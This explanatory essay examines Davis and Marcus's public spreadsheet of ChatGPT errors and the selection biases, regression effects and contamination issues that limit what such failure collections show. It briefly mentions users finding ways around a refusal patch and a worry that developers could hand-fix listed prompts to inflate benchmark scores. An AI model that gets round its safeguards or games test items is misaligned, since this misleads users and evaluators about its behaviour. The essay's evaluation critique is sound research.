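# Davis and Marcus's tracker of ChatGPT errors: what a collection of failures can show

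## What the error tracker was and how it worked

The ChatGPT/LLM Errors tracker was a public spreadsheet of wrong answers from ChatGPT and similar programs. Ernest Davis, a professor of computer science at New York University, and Gary Marcus, a scientist, author and entrepreneur, opened it in January 2023, with a web form that let anyone add an example. The two had written a book together, *Rebooting AI*, and were well-known critics of the technology behind ChatGPT. They offered the collection to balance enthusiastic press coverage and to help people judge how much such programs understand the world.

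ChatGPT is a chatbot that the company OpenAI built on its GPT-3 model and released on 30 November 2022. GPT-3 is a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on a very large amount of text until it can continue or answer a prompt, which is the text a user types in. More than a million people tried ChatGPT within days of its release, and many of them posted its mistakes online.

An LLM produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one, usually a likely one but not always the most likely. The next probabilities depend on the pieces already drawn, so a small early difference can make two answers diverge. The same prompt can therefore get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Rolf Schwitter, an early contributor to the tracker, gave ChatGPT the same problem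 four times on 1 January 2023. It described three apartments and asked which was best for someone who wanted quiet most, then a low price per star, then a high star rating. All four answers picked the right apartment, but each gave different reasons, and some of the reasons were false. The first answer, for example, put all three apartments on a main street, although the problem had put only one there.

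### The case for a public collection

Marcus and Davis had spent several years devising their own tests of LLMs, including a set for GPT-3 in 2020. They announced the tracker in a 2023 post, *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, where they wrote that these tests had only scratched the surface. After ChatGPT's release, strangers were running similar experiments, often more inventive ones, and posting or emailing the results. But the reports were scattered across social media, and outside scientists could not see any records OpenAI might be keeping.

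Random variation in ChatGPT's answers was one reason to gather the reports. Marcus and Davis gave the example of a question about the gender of the first female US president (they left out the word "female", as a reader pointed out). To their knowledge, it had drawn correct answers, incorrect answers and evasions. They warned that anyone who reran the examples in the post might get the same mistake, a correct answer or a new mistake. One reader tried them and reported that ChatGPT got everything right. That could have been chance, or OpenAI could have changed the system in the meantime.

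Another reason was the secrecy of the training data. Marcus and Davis cited work by Razeghi and colleagues, who had found that LLMs do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their training text, such as 24, than with rarer ones, such as 23. A correct answer may therefore depend partly on similar examples in the data, and nobody outside the company can tell how much without access to it. Marcus and Davis concluded that the best an outsider can do is document general tendencies, and that "no single example can suffice". This also applies to failures, since a wrong answer may depend on an irrelevant detail such as the choice of number.

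There were also more things to test than Davis and Marcus could think of themselves. They had been thinking about the limits of LLMs for three years, and about simple arithmetic in particular, but had never thought to check whether the models could count. Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Marcus and Davis thought the public's tests compared favourably with many benchmarks, mainly because they were so varied. They had a point about variety, but a benchmark score also counts right answers, which the tracker did not record.

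The last reason was publicity, because they thought few people realised how widespread the errors were. They complained about a Twitter thread that had wrongly declared the problems solved, and about press coverage that dwelt on the successes, such as an article by Kevin Roose in the *New York Times*. They also had evidence that public reports could get companies to act. Some weeks earlier, Meta had withdrawn the public version of Galactica, an LLM for science, within forty-eight hours of an outcry over its output. After the researcher Steven Piantadosi posted examples of racist and sexist answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI quickly patched the chatbot to refuse such requests, though users soon found ways around the patch.

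Marcus and Davis called the errors inevitable in a system trained to produce plausible words rather than engage with meaning, but they did not say that the list proved this. They invited readers to look at the entries, try to find out how replicable the errors were, and then form a judgement about ChatGPT's understanding and about whether its output was trustworthy enough for a given use. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, republished the post, so it reached computer scientists as well as Marcus's newsletter readers.

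### From form to spreadsheet

Five colleagues joined the project: Jim Hendler, William Hsu, Evelina Leivada, Vered Shwartz and Michael Witbrock. Michael Ma gave technical help.

Contributors reported errors through a web form. They had to name the model that had made the mistake, briefly describe what had gone wrong, and provide a screenshot or a copy of the exchange as evidence. They also had to give an email address, which the organisers used for verification and did not publish. They could also add the type of error, a link to an outside page such as a tweet, and comments. Each entry then appeared, with its time of submission, as a row in a spreadsheet that anyone could read.

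The organisers described their list of error types as rough, arbitrary and incomplete, and contributors could add their own. Many did, so labels such as "Feeble humor", "Botched document summary" and "Misunderstanding 'same'" appear alongside "Math", "Logic" and "Physical Reasoning". The organisers also did little filtering. They wrote that they preferred to include too much rather than too little, and that they did not find every example fully compelling. One early row is Marcus's own test of the form, described as "weird stuff i am testing". Another concerns a picture from Midjourney, which is an image generator, not a language model. In a third, the contributor objects to ChatGPT's defence of bias reduction, which is more a political disagreement than an error.

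### The first 98 rows

The first 98 rows cover only the opening days of the collection, from 5 to 10 January 2023. Of these, 27 arrived on 10 January, by a little after 4 p.m. on the spreadsheet's clock.

Davis submitted 40 of the 98 entries, including 18 of the 20 from the first day. Of his 40, 27 passed on errors that other people had found, which he took from tweets, LinkedIn posts and acquaintances' experiments. Seven came from Andrew Sundstrom. So fewer people submitted entries to the early tracker than the phrase "anyone can submit" suggests, although the errors came from a fairly wide circle of people.

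Contributors could give an entry several labels. "Logic" appears on 29 rows, "Misinformation / Factual Error" on 24, some form of "Math" on 22 and "Physical Reasoning" on 17. These numbers reflect what people chose to test and report, so they cannot be used to rank ChatGPT's weaknesses. Some errors were also entered more than once. Davis entered a tweet by Max Little in which ChatGPT explained how genes code for types of stars, and Little entered the same tweet a few hours later. Bill Benzon twice submitted ChatGPT's difficulty with a variant of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

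Four cases give an idea of how much an entry could establish.

The first entry is a question about an eclipse. Davis took it from an article he published in 2014, long before ChatGPT, and described the answer as invalid physical reasoning. The row holds a screenshot and a link to the article but not the question as text, so anyone repeating the test has to copy it from the image or look it up. Most of the early rows have this drawback. Henry Minsky's entry, also under physical reasoning, is easier to use because it gives the whole exchange, which lets a reader see the wrong step in the reasoning as well as the wrong answer. Minsky asked which holds more water after someone pours a cupful from a tall thin glass into a wide pot. ChatGPT chose the pot because a wide pot has more room, confusing the size of the container with the amount of liquid in it.

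John Warner posted a list of seven references from Davinci-3, a version of GPT-3. Davis added it to the tracker and remarked that none of the seven existed and that their titles were curiously alike. A reader can check whether the references exist by searching library catalogues, without needing a theory of reasoning. One such list is reason enough for a student or a lawyer to check every reference the model supplies, though the entry doesn't show how often the model invents them.

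The "next to" error is harder to interpret. A transitive relation carries over from one pair to the next, so if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. "Next to" is not transitive, since the people at either end of a row of three are not next to each other. On 6 December 2022, Sundstrom caught ChatGPT reasoning as if it were. The description in the tracker is that ChatGPT "believes" the relation to be transitive, but a single exchange is too little evidence for that, because it cannot separate a settled misconception from one unlucky draw of words. Telling them apart would require asking about houses, chairs and countries as well, in several wordings, to see whether the mistake recurred.

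Jim Salsman's riddles are unusual because Salsman also reported ChatGPT's successes. The riddles came from a BuzzFeed page of five puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. ChatGPT failed three of them, and Salsman noted in the comments that it had answered the other two correctly. In one that it failed, Allison, Bruce and Cindy are each either an ally, who only tells the truth, or an enemy, who only lies. Allison speaks in a strange language, Bruce translates her words as a confession that she is an enemy, and Cindy replies that Bruce is lying. The task is to work out who is an ally. Nobody can confess to being an enemy, because an ally would be lying and an enemy would be telling the truth. Bruce's translation is therefore false, so Cindy is right and must be an ally.

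That note gives the total number of attempts, and so an error rate of three in five. The estimate is very rough, since a result of three failures in five attempts is compatible with a true rate of 15 per cent or 90 per cent, but most rows give less information than this. The two correct answers are mentioned only in the comments field and don't have their own rows, as the three failures do.

### What contributors did not have to report

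The largest gap in the tracker's records is the number of attempts behind each error. If a model gets a certain question wrong one time in ten, a person who asks it ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer (one minus 0.9 to the tenth power) and can then submit a genuine screenshot. The screenshot would look the same if the model got the question wrong every time. Some contributors volunteered the number of attempts, as Schwitter did with his four runs.

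The tracker left out successes by design. Marcus and Davis conceded that one could argue for including them, but replied that another site, ShareGPT, already collected ChatGPT conversations of all kinds. This does not fully answer the objection, because measuring how often ChatGPT fails at a task such as ordering the events in a story requires both right and wrong answers to the same sort of question, and a general collection of conversations does not provide that. A few comments show that comparing a failure with a similar case ChatGPT handled locates the difficulty better than the failure alone. Tim Finin, for example, reported that ChatGPT handled the sentence "I saw the man on the hill with a telescope" well enough but had trouble when the telescope was changed to a water tower.

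Contributors named the model but did not have to give its version. In 90 of the 98 rows the entry is just "ChatGPT", though OpenAI was changing the chatbot at the time. Schwitter listed the model for his apartment problem as "GPT-3" but wrote that he had sent it to ChatGPT. The time stamps don't reliably identify the version either, because they record when an example was submitted, not when it was tested. Davis ran the first real test in the list, about taking an object out of a container, on the day of ChatGPT's release and entered it 36 days later. Piantadosi's example was out of date when it was entered, and Davis noted beside it that ChatGPT no longer behaved that way.

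The tracker also didn't compare the models' errors with people's. Leivada's entry shows why a comparison would help. She told a model that a chocolate bar and a candy cost €1.10 together and that the bar cost €1 more than the candy, then asked the price of the candy. The model answered ten cents. The correct answer is five, but psychologists have long used a version of this puzzle because so many people also say ten cents. When Leivada laid out the correct solution, the model rejected it and ended up agreeing that the bar alone cost more than €1.10, the price of both items together. Few people would make that second mistake, though only a test with people could show how few.

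Two of the tracker's organisers, Marcus and Leivada, took part in a study that filled several of these gaps. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) gave seven models a set of comprehension questions. They asked each question several times in two settings, one that allowed only one-word replies and one with no length limit. They also gave the same prompts to 400 people, who did better than the models. The models made kinds of errors that people do not. Because Dentella and colleagues fixed the questions in advance and counted every answer, their study is much stronger evidence of a gap between those models and people than any number of tracker rows, though it covers a far narrower range of tasks.

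### Other collections of the same year

giuven95 (2023) started a similar list, *chatgpt-failures*, on the code-sharing site GitHub on 2 January, three days before the tracker's first row, and last updated it on 7 April. It was a smaller, personal project, but giuven95 noted whether errors were reproducible, which the tracker's organisers left to their readers.

Borji (2023) collected the same sort of material in an academic paper, *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*, which was first posted in February and was in its eighth version by early April. Borji sorted the failures into eleven categories, took most of the examples from Twitter, and credited the GitHub list. The paper includes more of the context a reader needs, because Borji points out errors that later versions of ChatGPT no longer made and in one case reports ten failed attempts. But it too starts from answers that people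 had noticed because they were wrong.

The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, also received many reports about ChatGPT that January. Lam (2023), in *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues*, sorted them by type of harm, including academic dishonesty. The database and the tracker have limited overlap because one collects harms and the other collects errors. For example, a case of a student handing in a flawless ChatGPT essay belongs only in the database, and a harmless error such as a miscounted word belongs only in the tracker. Still, Sean McGregor, who led the database, asked under the tracker's launch post whether the database could copy suitable entries, and was told it could if it pointed back to the tracker.

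Others borrowed the format, including Fox, who named the tracker as the inspiration for a form in *AI in Business & Entrepreneurship* for errors that professionals and entrepreneurs ran into. Like the tracker, the form required an email address for validation. Contributors also had to agree to scientific analysis of their examples.

Borji cites the tracker as a community "benchmark", a generous word for a list that kept growing and had no scoring rule. One reader of the launch post, who was already trying the tracker's entries on other systems, proposed scoring a new model by giving it about twenty entries drawn at random and having a person count the good answers. The same reader warned that if the test became popular, developers might fix the answers to the listed prompts by hand, as Volkswagen had rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, and the score would rise without the model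 getting any better.

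## The charge of cherry-picking

Cherry-picking means presenting the cases that favour a conclusion and leaving out those that do not. It is one cause of selection bias, the distortion that arises when whether a case enters the sample depends on the outcome under study. Selection bias can also arise without any intent to mislead. If a thousand honest users each post only the ChatGPT answers that made them laugh, the posts will give a poor idea of what ChatGPT usually writes.

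The tracker is an obvious target for the charge because it accepted only errors, but no published critic appears to have made the charge against it by name. In *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*, Borji approves of it as part of an effort to replace subjective opinions with a standard set of questions. The published criticism concerns tests that Davis and Marcus devised themselves. In *My Bet* (2022), for instance, the blogger Scott Alexander took up their tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3, mainly to see whether a newer model still failed them. Those tests have fuller records than the tracker, so they show more clearly how selection affected the results.

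### Four filters

Selection can happen when someone writes the questions, decides which to keep, or records the answers, and when other people pass the results on.

Testers who want to find a model's limits write hard questions. One in Borji's archive asks how many of five birds are left on a branch after you shoot one off it. ChatGPT answered four, which Borji counts as a failure because the other birds would presumably fly away, leaving none. A high error rate on riddles like this reveals little about how often a model gets ordinary questions wrong, but asking them is fine if the tester reports the result as one about riddles. Many contributors to the tracker set traps of this kind, but others found errors without them. Mark Achbar, for example, read what ChatGPT had written about him and found the wrong age and the wrong home town.

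A tester can also try questions first and keep only those the model fails. The tracker's rules did not require or prevent this. Jim Salsman submitted a puzzle about three stacked boxes as the simplest spatial error Salsman could find on Twitter. Salsman then turned it into a question about the order of the letters A, B and C and submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer as "Simplest error so far". Salsman did not record whether ChatGPT had answered any other variants correctly.

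Recording only failures is the filter that plainly applies to the whole tracker, since the organisers chose it.

The last filter is people's preference for sharing striking mistakes online. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) describes the "collective online mirth" over AI advice to eat one small rock a day. Davis took many of the tracker's early entries from social media, where a genetic theory of stars spreads further than a slightly wrong date. The launch post, *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, also asked readers for "intriguing errors". But the organisers screened submissions lightly, so the tracker also includes dull complaints, such as Tripat Gill's that ChatGPT wrote lame and generic advertising slogans.

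Collections of other kinds of failure have the same problem. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of publicly reported spreadsheet disasters, warns that its cases over-represent severe, public incidents and under-represent quiet errors and errors corrected internally. It proposes comparing the cases with audit data to see whether the same patterns appear in less public failures. The equivalent for the tracker would be a random sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which only OpenAI could have drawn.

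### Why the number of attempts matters

An error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Suppose that people typed 10 million prompts into ChatGPT. If it got 1 per cent of them wrong, there would be 100,000 failures. If it got 0.01 per cent wrong, there would be 1,000. Either would be enough to fill a list of a hundred, so we cannot work out the error rate from the length of the list.

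The error rate matters to users. Someone who asked twenty questions a day would see an error about every five days if the rate were 1 in 100, and about every 500 days if it were 1 in 10,000.

The number of entries in a list of reported errors is the number of prompts times the error rate times the share of errors that people report. If users typed 10 million prompts, a list of 100 errors could mean that ChatGPT got 1% of them wrong and people reported one error in a thousand, or that it got 0.01% wrong and people reported one in ten. Nobody knows what share of errors people report, so nobody can calculate the error rate from the list. A list of 5,000 different failures would rule out the lower rate for those 10 million prompts, because that rate would produce only 1,000 errors, but users would have typed many more prompts by the time the list grew that long.

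The share of errors that people report can also differ between types of error. Anyone can check how many letters a word has, while spotting a false statement about a minor historical figure takes knowledge or a search. If ChatGPT made equal numbers of both mistakes, but people reported one counting error in a hundred and one historical error in a thousand, the list would hold ten times as many counting errors as historical ones.

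Marcus and Davis could reply that they had set out to document the range of errors, not their rate, so they didn't need to know how many answers ChatGPT had given in total. Each genuine entry shows that ChatGPT can make a certain mistake, and a varied list shows that it can make many kinds. This is a good defence of the list, but in the launch post they also complained that few people realised how "pervasive" the errors were. That is a claim about frequency, and the tracker could not support it, because with millions of people typing whatever they liked, even a model that was rarely wrong would have produced a varied list.

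### The 2020 tests of GPT-3

Davis and Marcus published their best-known test in August 2020, two and a half years before the tracker. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued that GPT-3 wrote fluently but had a poor grasp of reality. OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for research access while letting journalists use the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access, ran their prompts for them. Most of the prompts began a little story for GPT-3 to continue.

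They put all 157 results online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). Davis and Marcus (2022) later explained in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that these came from only about 80 distinct examples, because Summers-Stay ran almost every prompt at two settings. The settings differed mainly in temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 always gave the continuation it rated most probable. At 0.7, which Summers-Stay preferred, it sometimes used less likely words. Summers-Stay ran nine of the examples only at zero.

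Marcus and Davis graded each continuation themselves. They marked it a success if it was reasonable, a failure if clearly unreasonable, and flawed if nearly right or barely possible. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

GPT-3 failed a little under half the time, but Marcus and Davis called the totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be difficult for the technology of the day and had counted some of them more than once. In one prompt, for example, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The first version accidentally left out "juice" after "cranberry", so Summers-Stay also ran a corrected version. GPT-3 treated the drink as harmful or alarming at both settings in both versions, so this one idea accounted for four of the 70 failures.

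The most serious distortion came from a pre-test. Before sending the prompts to Summers-Stay, Marcus and Davis tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game answered reasonably, and they kept no record of those prompts. Suppose they dropped 20 prompts and kept 80, and GPT-3 failed 40 of the 80. If GPT-3 would have handled the dropped prompts as well as the game did, its failure rate on all the prompts they wrote would be 40 per cent. If they had dropped 320 instead, the published results would look the same, but the failure rate would be 10 per cent.

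Given this pre-test, 71 successes may seem like a lot. The most likely explanation is that AI Dungeon ran the model differently and its answers varied by chance, so GPT-3 could correctly answer some prompts that the game had once got wrong.

The magazine article printed a much narrower selection of six failures, one for each type of reasoning or error it discussed. In at least two of the six, GPT-3 had done better on the same prompt at the other temperature setting. One prompt begins with a person stirring lemonade with a cigarette, and the printed continuation changes the subject to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis graded a success. In another prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The article printed a continuation in which the door is sawn in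 half, but at the higher temperature GPT-3 had proposed taking the table apart, which was also graded a success.

The article linked to the complete results, so any reader could find this out. But it didn't give the totals or hint at the pre-test, and the printed examples are cherry-picked in the ordinary sense of the word.

The unprinted successes weaken one part of Marcus and Davis's argument more than the other. They argued that GPT-3 couldn't be trusted because nobody could know in advance which wording would get a right answer. They conceded that it had called the juice mixture safe when they turned the story into a multiple-choice question with a long introduction. The unprinted successes support this part of the argument, since a program is hard to rely on if a change of settings takes it from taking a table apart to sawing up a door. But the article also claimed that GPT-3 had no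 sense at all of how words relate to the world. Most readers never saw the successes, which are evidence against that claim, or at least something Marcus and Davis have to explain.

Marcus defended the tests in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his June 2022 reply to Alexander. He recalled that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had promised him and Davis priority access, reasoning that fair criticism helps progress, but had never followed up. Until the public got access in November 2021, they relied on favours and did not want to ask for too much. Marcus accepted that such testing could yield only "a pretty good hunch". They ran only 14 tests on DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, using Scott Aaronson's access, and again posted all the data.

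OpenAI's refusal explains why Marcus and Davis had a small sample and tried their ideas on a game first, but not why there is no record of the prompts they dropped, which would have been easy to tally. However, critics know about the pre-test only because Marcus and Davis disclosed it. They also warned other researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark.

### Davis's experiments of 2022

Once GPT-3 was open to the public, Davis could test it directly. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) described one set of results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". He estimated that the set included most of the experiments he had run. He said he had left out about ten correct answers about a story featuring Chloe and Alexander. He had also left out some Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, because he was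 confident that GPT-3 would do well on them.

Both kinds of question appear as failures among the tracker's first rows. In January 2023 Davis entered two ChatGPT errors about a story involving Chloe, including a failure to infer that she saw Alex, and one error on a Winograd schema about whether something fits. An earlier model had correctly answered about ten questions on what seems to be the same story. This is not a contradiction, because ChatGPT was a different model and the questions may have differed, but a reader who had only the tracker would not know about the earlier correct answers.

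The best-known example in the 2022 set asks when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, will be alive again. GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, the time for a new cow to be born. According to Marcus, this was Davis's first attempt to defeat "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had improved GPT-3's scores when users added it to a prompt. So Davis had not discarded a string of successes before finding this failure, but he had started with a kind of question that he and Marcus had used before.

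He also kept some of the better answers to variations on it. When asked whether the cow would *ever* be alive again, GPT-3 answered no. That correct answer makes the failure more informative, because it suggests that GPT-3 could produce the relevant fact about death but answered the original question as if the opposite were true.

Some of the other examples were a response to the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who had complained that it was unfair to test GPT-3 without first telling it to give correct answers. Davis added instructions of that sort and still got errors. The errors show that such instructions didn't prevent every mistake, but not how much they helped, because Davis had chosen the set partly for its failures.

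### Selected successes

Enthusiasts also selected their examples. A 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, described how easily this happened in AI Dungeon. Players could undo an answer and retry until they got a good one, or trim off the part that spoiled it. They tended to share the interesting transcripts, and other people reshared the most interesting of those. Some were open about their selection. The blog that published *The Generative Age* also ran an interview with Marcus Aurelius written by GPT-3, with a note that the blogger had picked the best responses.

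One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the critics were worse. The commenter argued that a bad prompt could hide an ability almost completely, and that a temperature of zero could add to the problem. If the most probable answer is wrong, the model will give it every time, even where drawing several answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one. This is a fair warning about the 2020 tests, in which just over half the runs were at zero. It may explain the table saw error, since GPT-3's answer had the door sawed up at zero but was sensible at 0.7, but it does not explain the lemonade error, where the absurd answer came at 0.7 and the sensible one at zero.

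Picked successes do not correct for picked failures. A good answer on a player's tenth try shows that GPT-3 can produce one, and a critic's bad answer shows that it can fail, but the two transcripts together do not help estimate how often it fails. Another commenter had started to note every retry and include some runs that went wrong, which helps. Davis has gone further in some later work. His page *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists a test from July 2025 in which he gave three versions of ChatGPT a set of 20 mathematics problems. He wrote the problems himself, so they are not a random sample of mathematics, but readers at least know how many there were.

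## What happened to the recorded failures in later models

Anyone can type an old failed prompt into a new model and check whether it still makes the mistake. Scott Alexander did this in June 2022 for *My Bet*, using the newest version of GPT-3. He tried nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in January 2020 and the six that Marcus and Davis had printed as GPT-3 failures in their August 2020 magazine article.

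The newer model got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strict the marking is. For example, GPT-2 had given five as the total of two trophies and one more, and the newer model gave three. In one doubtful case, the model had to fill in which language someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluently. It wrote "Spanish", which Alexander thought reasonable because Americans who mention being fluent in a language rarely mean English. Of the six GPT-3 failures, he counted four as clearly fixed and gave half a mark for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers who decides to wear a bathing suit to court, for a total of 4.5. He concluded that each failure Marcus reported went away within a year or two, in the next model.

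In his reply, Marcus published Davis's objection that Alexander had tested only examples that the old version got wrong. Alexander therefore could not have detected any "backsliding", where the new version fails on examples that the old one got right.

### How failures can disappear without a better model

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time. On the first run it fails about 50 of them. If someone reruns those 50, it will answer about 25 correctly, even though the model hasn't changed. Rerunning the 50 successes would produce about 25 failures, but someone who collects only failures would miss these new ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again.

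The effect is smaller if the model's answers depend less on chance. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly on 50 of the questions and a 10 per cent chance on the other 50. It still gets about 50 wrong on the first run, 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones. On a rerun, it gets about nine of those 50 right, which is 18 per cent instead of half. To work out how much of an improvement is luck, we therefore need the old model's results from several tries at the same question, and a single screenshot records only one.

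The record of what happened to the six printed GPT-3 failures is partial. Alexander counted four as fixed, but the old GPT-3 had already handled two of those, the lemonade and the dining table, at the other temperature setting in 2020.

Davis and Marcus responded to Alexander by rerunning the whole set. On 7 June 2022 they reported results for 80 examples on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 then open to the public, at a temperature of 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in 2020.

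Chance could easily produce a difference of five points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in such a difference, is the square root of (0.45 × 0.55 / 157 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or about 7 points. The results are compatible with a change between a fall of about 9 points and a rise of about 18. This range is rough because most of the 157 runs in 2020 were pairs of runs of the same prompt. Davis and Marcus wrote that there had been only a slight improvement, which describes their tally correctly, but a large one is also compatible with the data. They had also discouraged other people from using this set to measure progress.

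Davis and Marcus did find that a later model could fail where an earlier one had succeeded. In one prompt, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Davis and Marcus noted that the way developers train these models doesn't guarantee that a later version will keep every correct answer of an earlier one. That is true, but they ran the frogs prompt only once in 2022, at a setting that lets answers vary by chance. The wrong answer could have been due to chance, as could some of the repairs Alexander reported.

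In the full rerun, the six printed failures produced three successes, one flawed answer and two failures, the same 50 per cent success rate as the whole set. The examples that had made GPT-3 look worst in 2020 were about as hard as the rest in 2022, as we would expect from regression to the mean, though six is a very small sample. Part of the gap between this result and Alexander's 4.5 comes from marking. Davis and Marcus got almost the same answer about the bathing suit as he did, but marked it as a failure because theirs added that a court might relax its dress code in hot weather.

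Davis and Marcus also wrote that the 2022 model was much less likely to go off topic or give absurd answers, and that its errors were subtler. The tally doesn't show this change because its only categories are success, flawed and failure.

### GPT-4 and the contamination objection

Marcus conceded that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he offered to bet that he and Davis would still find many failures of the same kinds within a day of getting GPT-4.

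In March 2023, an early user of GPT-4 gave it all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post, and it answered every one correctly. A model with an even chance on each prompt would get all fifteen right about once in 33,000 attempts, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The user had asked for short answers, which Alexander had not done, but that hardly explains a perfect score. Like Alexander, though, the user tested only prompts that earlier models had failed, so the result could not show whether GPT-4 failed any that those models had answered correctly.

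A more serious worry was contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. The prompts had been on the web since 2020, and in 2022 Marcus suggested that OpenAI might have added his examples to its secret training set. OpenAI's staff could have written correct answers to the published failures and trained the model on them, which would certainly help. OpenAI could also have collected the prompts along with millions of other web pages, but it is less obvious that this would help, because many of the pages containing them quoted the wrong answers to make fun of them.

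Rewording a question helps test whether a model has memorised the answer. If it has, changing the names, numbers or objects should make it fail, whereas success on many new variants would mean the improvement covers the whole class of question. In 2022, Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of his prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. In 2023, someone who reworded a couple of the prompts reported that GPT-4 did just as well. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the improvement involved more than memorised answers.

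A similar exchange took place in February 2025. Marcus had asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for a table of US states with their population, area and median household income, and it left some states out. A paying user gave the same request to o1, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it listed all fifty. The user also asked o1 to count the vowels in the names of US states, a variation on Marcus's question about Canadian provinces. It seemed to manage that too, so the improvement was not limited to Marcus's exact wording. But the user did not check every figure and expected that the tables still contained some mistakes. A failure report also needs to include the model version, because OpenAI was selling a better model than the one Marcus had tested.

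### Davis's science and mathematics problems

Davis's own retests are better evidence, because he reran complete sets and reported the successes. In the summer of 2023, Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 science and mathematics problems that they had written at high-school and college level (*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter Plug-ins*, 2023). They gave it either Wolfram Alpha, a calculation service, or Code Interpreter, which let it write and run programs. A year later, Davis gave the same problems to an early release of o1 (*Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, 2024). The table gives the number of fully correct answers.

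| Set of problems | Size | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-free | 53 | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 105 | 47 | 53 | 90 |

The total of 90 may be slightly too high. Davis discusses errors on three problems that he leaves out of his list of wrong answers, and in another set he counts five wrong answers but lists six. Counting these four as wrong would lower the total to 86. He also ran only three of the twelve problems that ask whether a route through three cities goes clockwise. The model had found a formula that worked, so he assumed it would get the other nine right. None of this changes the main result, a rise from about half correct to more than four-fifths on a set he had not chosen by looking at GPT-4's failures.

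The problems and answers had been online since September 2023, so later models could have been trained on them. Davis mentioned this risk of contamination but doubted that it had affected the results much. The remaining errors give his view some support because most of them involved spatial reasoning, whereas gaps in memorised answers might be scattered at random.

The eclipse problems are a good example because Davis had been asking about eclipses for years. The set that he and Marcus reran in 2022 had four prompts about an astronaut on the Moon during an eclipse, and GPT-3 failed all four. The later set had eight multiple-choice questions on the same theme. In 2024, o1-preview correctly answered the half about an astronaut in the Sea of Tranquility, but wrongly gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side, where the Earth is never visible.

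In June 2025 Davis wrote a mostly new test, which reduced the risk of contamination but made its scores not directly comparable with the earlier ones. *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) reports how three versions of ChatGPT did on twenty mathematics problems that he hoped would confuse them. The o3 model scored between 68 and 78 per cent, depending on partial credit. The smaller o4-mini-high scored 65 per cent, and about 83 per cent with web search switched on. Davis, who called himself a "notorious AI-skeptic", said the main lesson was how well the best version had done.

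Three of the twenty problems came from the 2023 set. All three versions now solved one about a pendulum, which o1-preview had got nearly right, and one about a rotated cube, which it had got badly wrong. They all failed the third, in which a satellite passes directly above a point at 40 degrees north and the task is to find when it will next cross the plane containing that circle of latitude. The plane cuts through the Earth parallel to the equator, so a satellite high above the point is not in it, but the models treated the two positions as the same. When Davis added the satellite's height, they switched to the other misreading and still got the problem wrong. A model can evidently learn to rotate a cube without learning to make this distinction, even though both count as "spatial reasoning".

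### Images and Alexander's bet

Davis and Marcus also kept a series of image-generation tests. In *Don't Ride This Bike!*, Marcus and Davis (2024) recalled that in 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could almost never follow instructions about the parts of objects. Davis reran the prompts in November 2024 and again the following July, giving ChatGPT-4o three tries at each and telling it after each try what was wrong. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) reported that failures had fallen from 11 of 17 prompts to four. The rabbit with four ears and the violin with no bridge were now correct. An aeroplane with eagle's wings still had its ordinary wings, and a bicycle without wheels had a chain that did not form a loop.

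Davis's retest was a fair check for backsliding because it included the prompts that had worked in 2024, and all of them still worked. The model was called "ChatGPT-4o" both times, so its name did not show that anything had changed.

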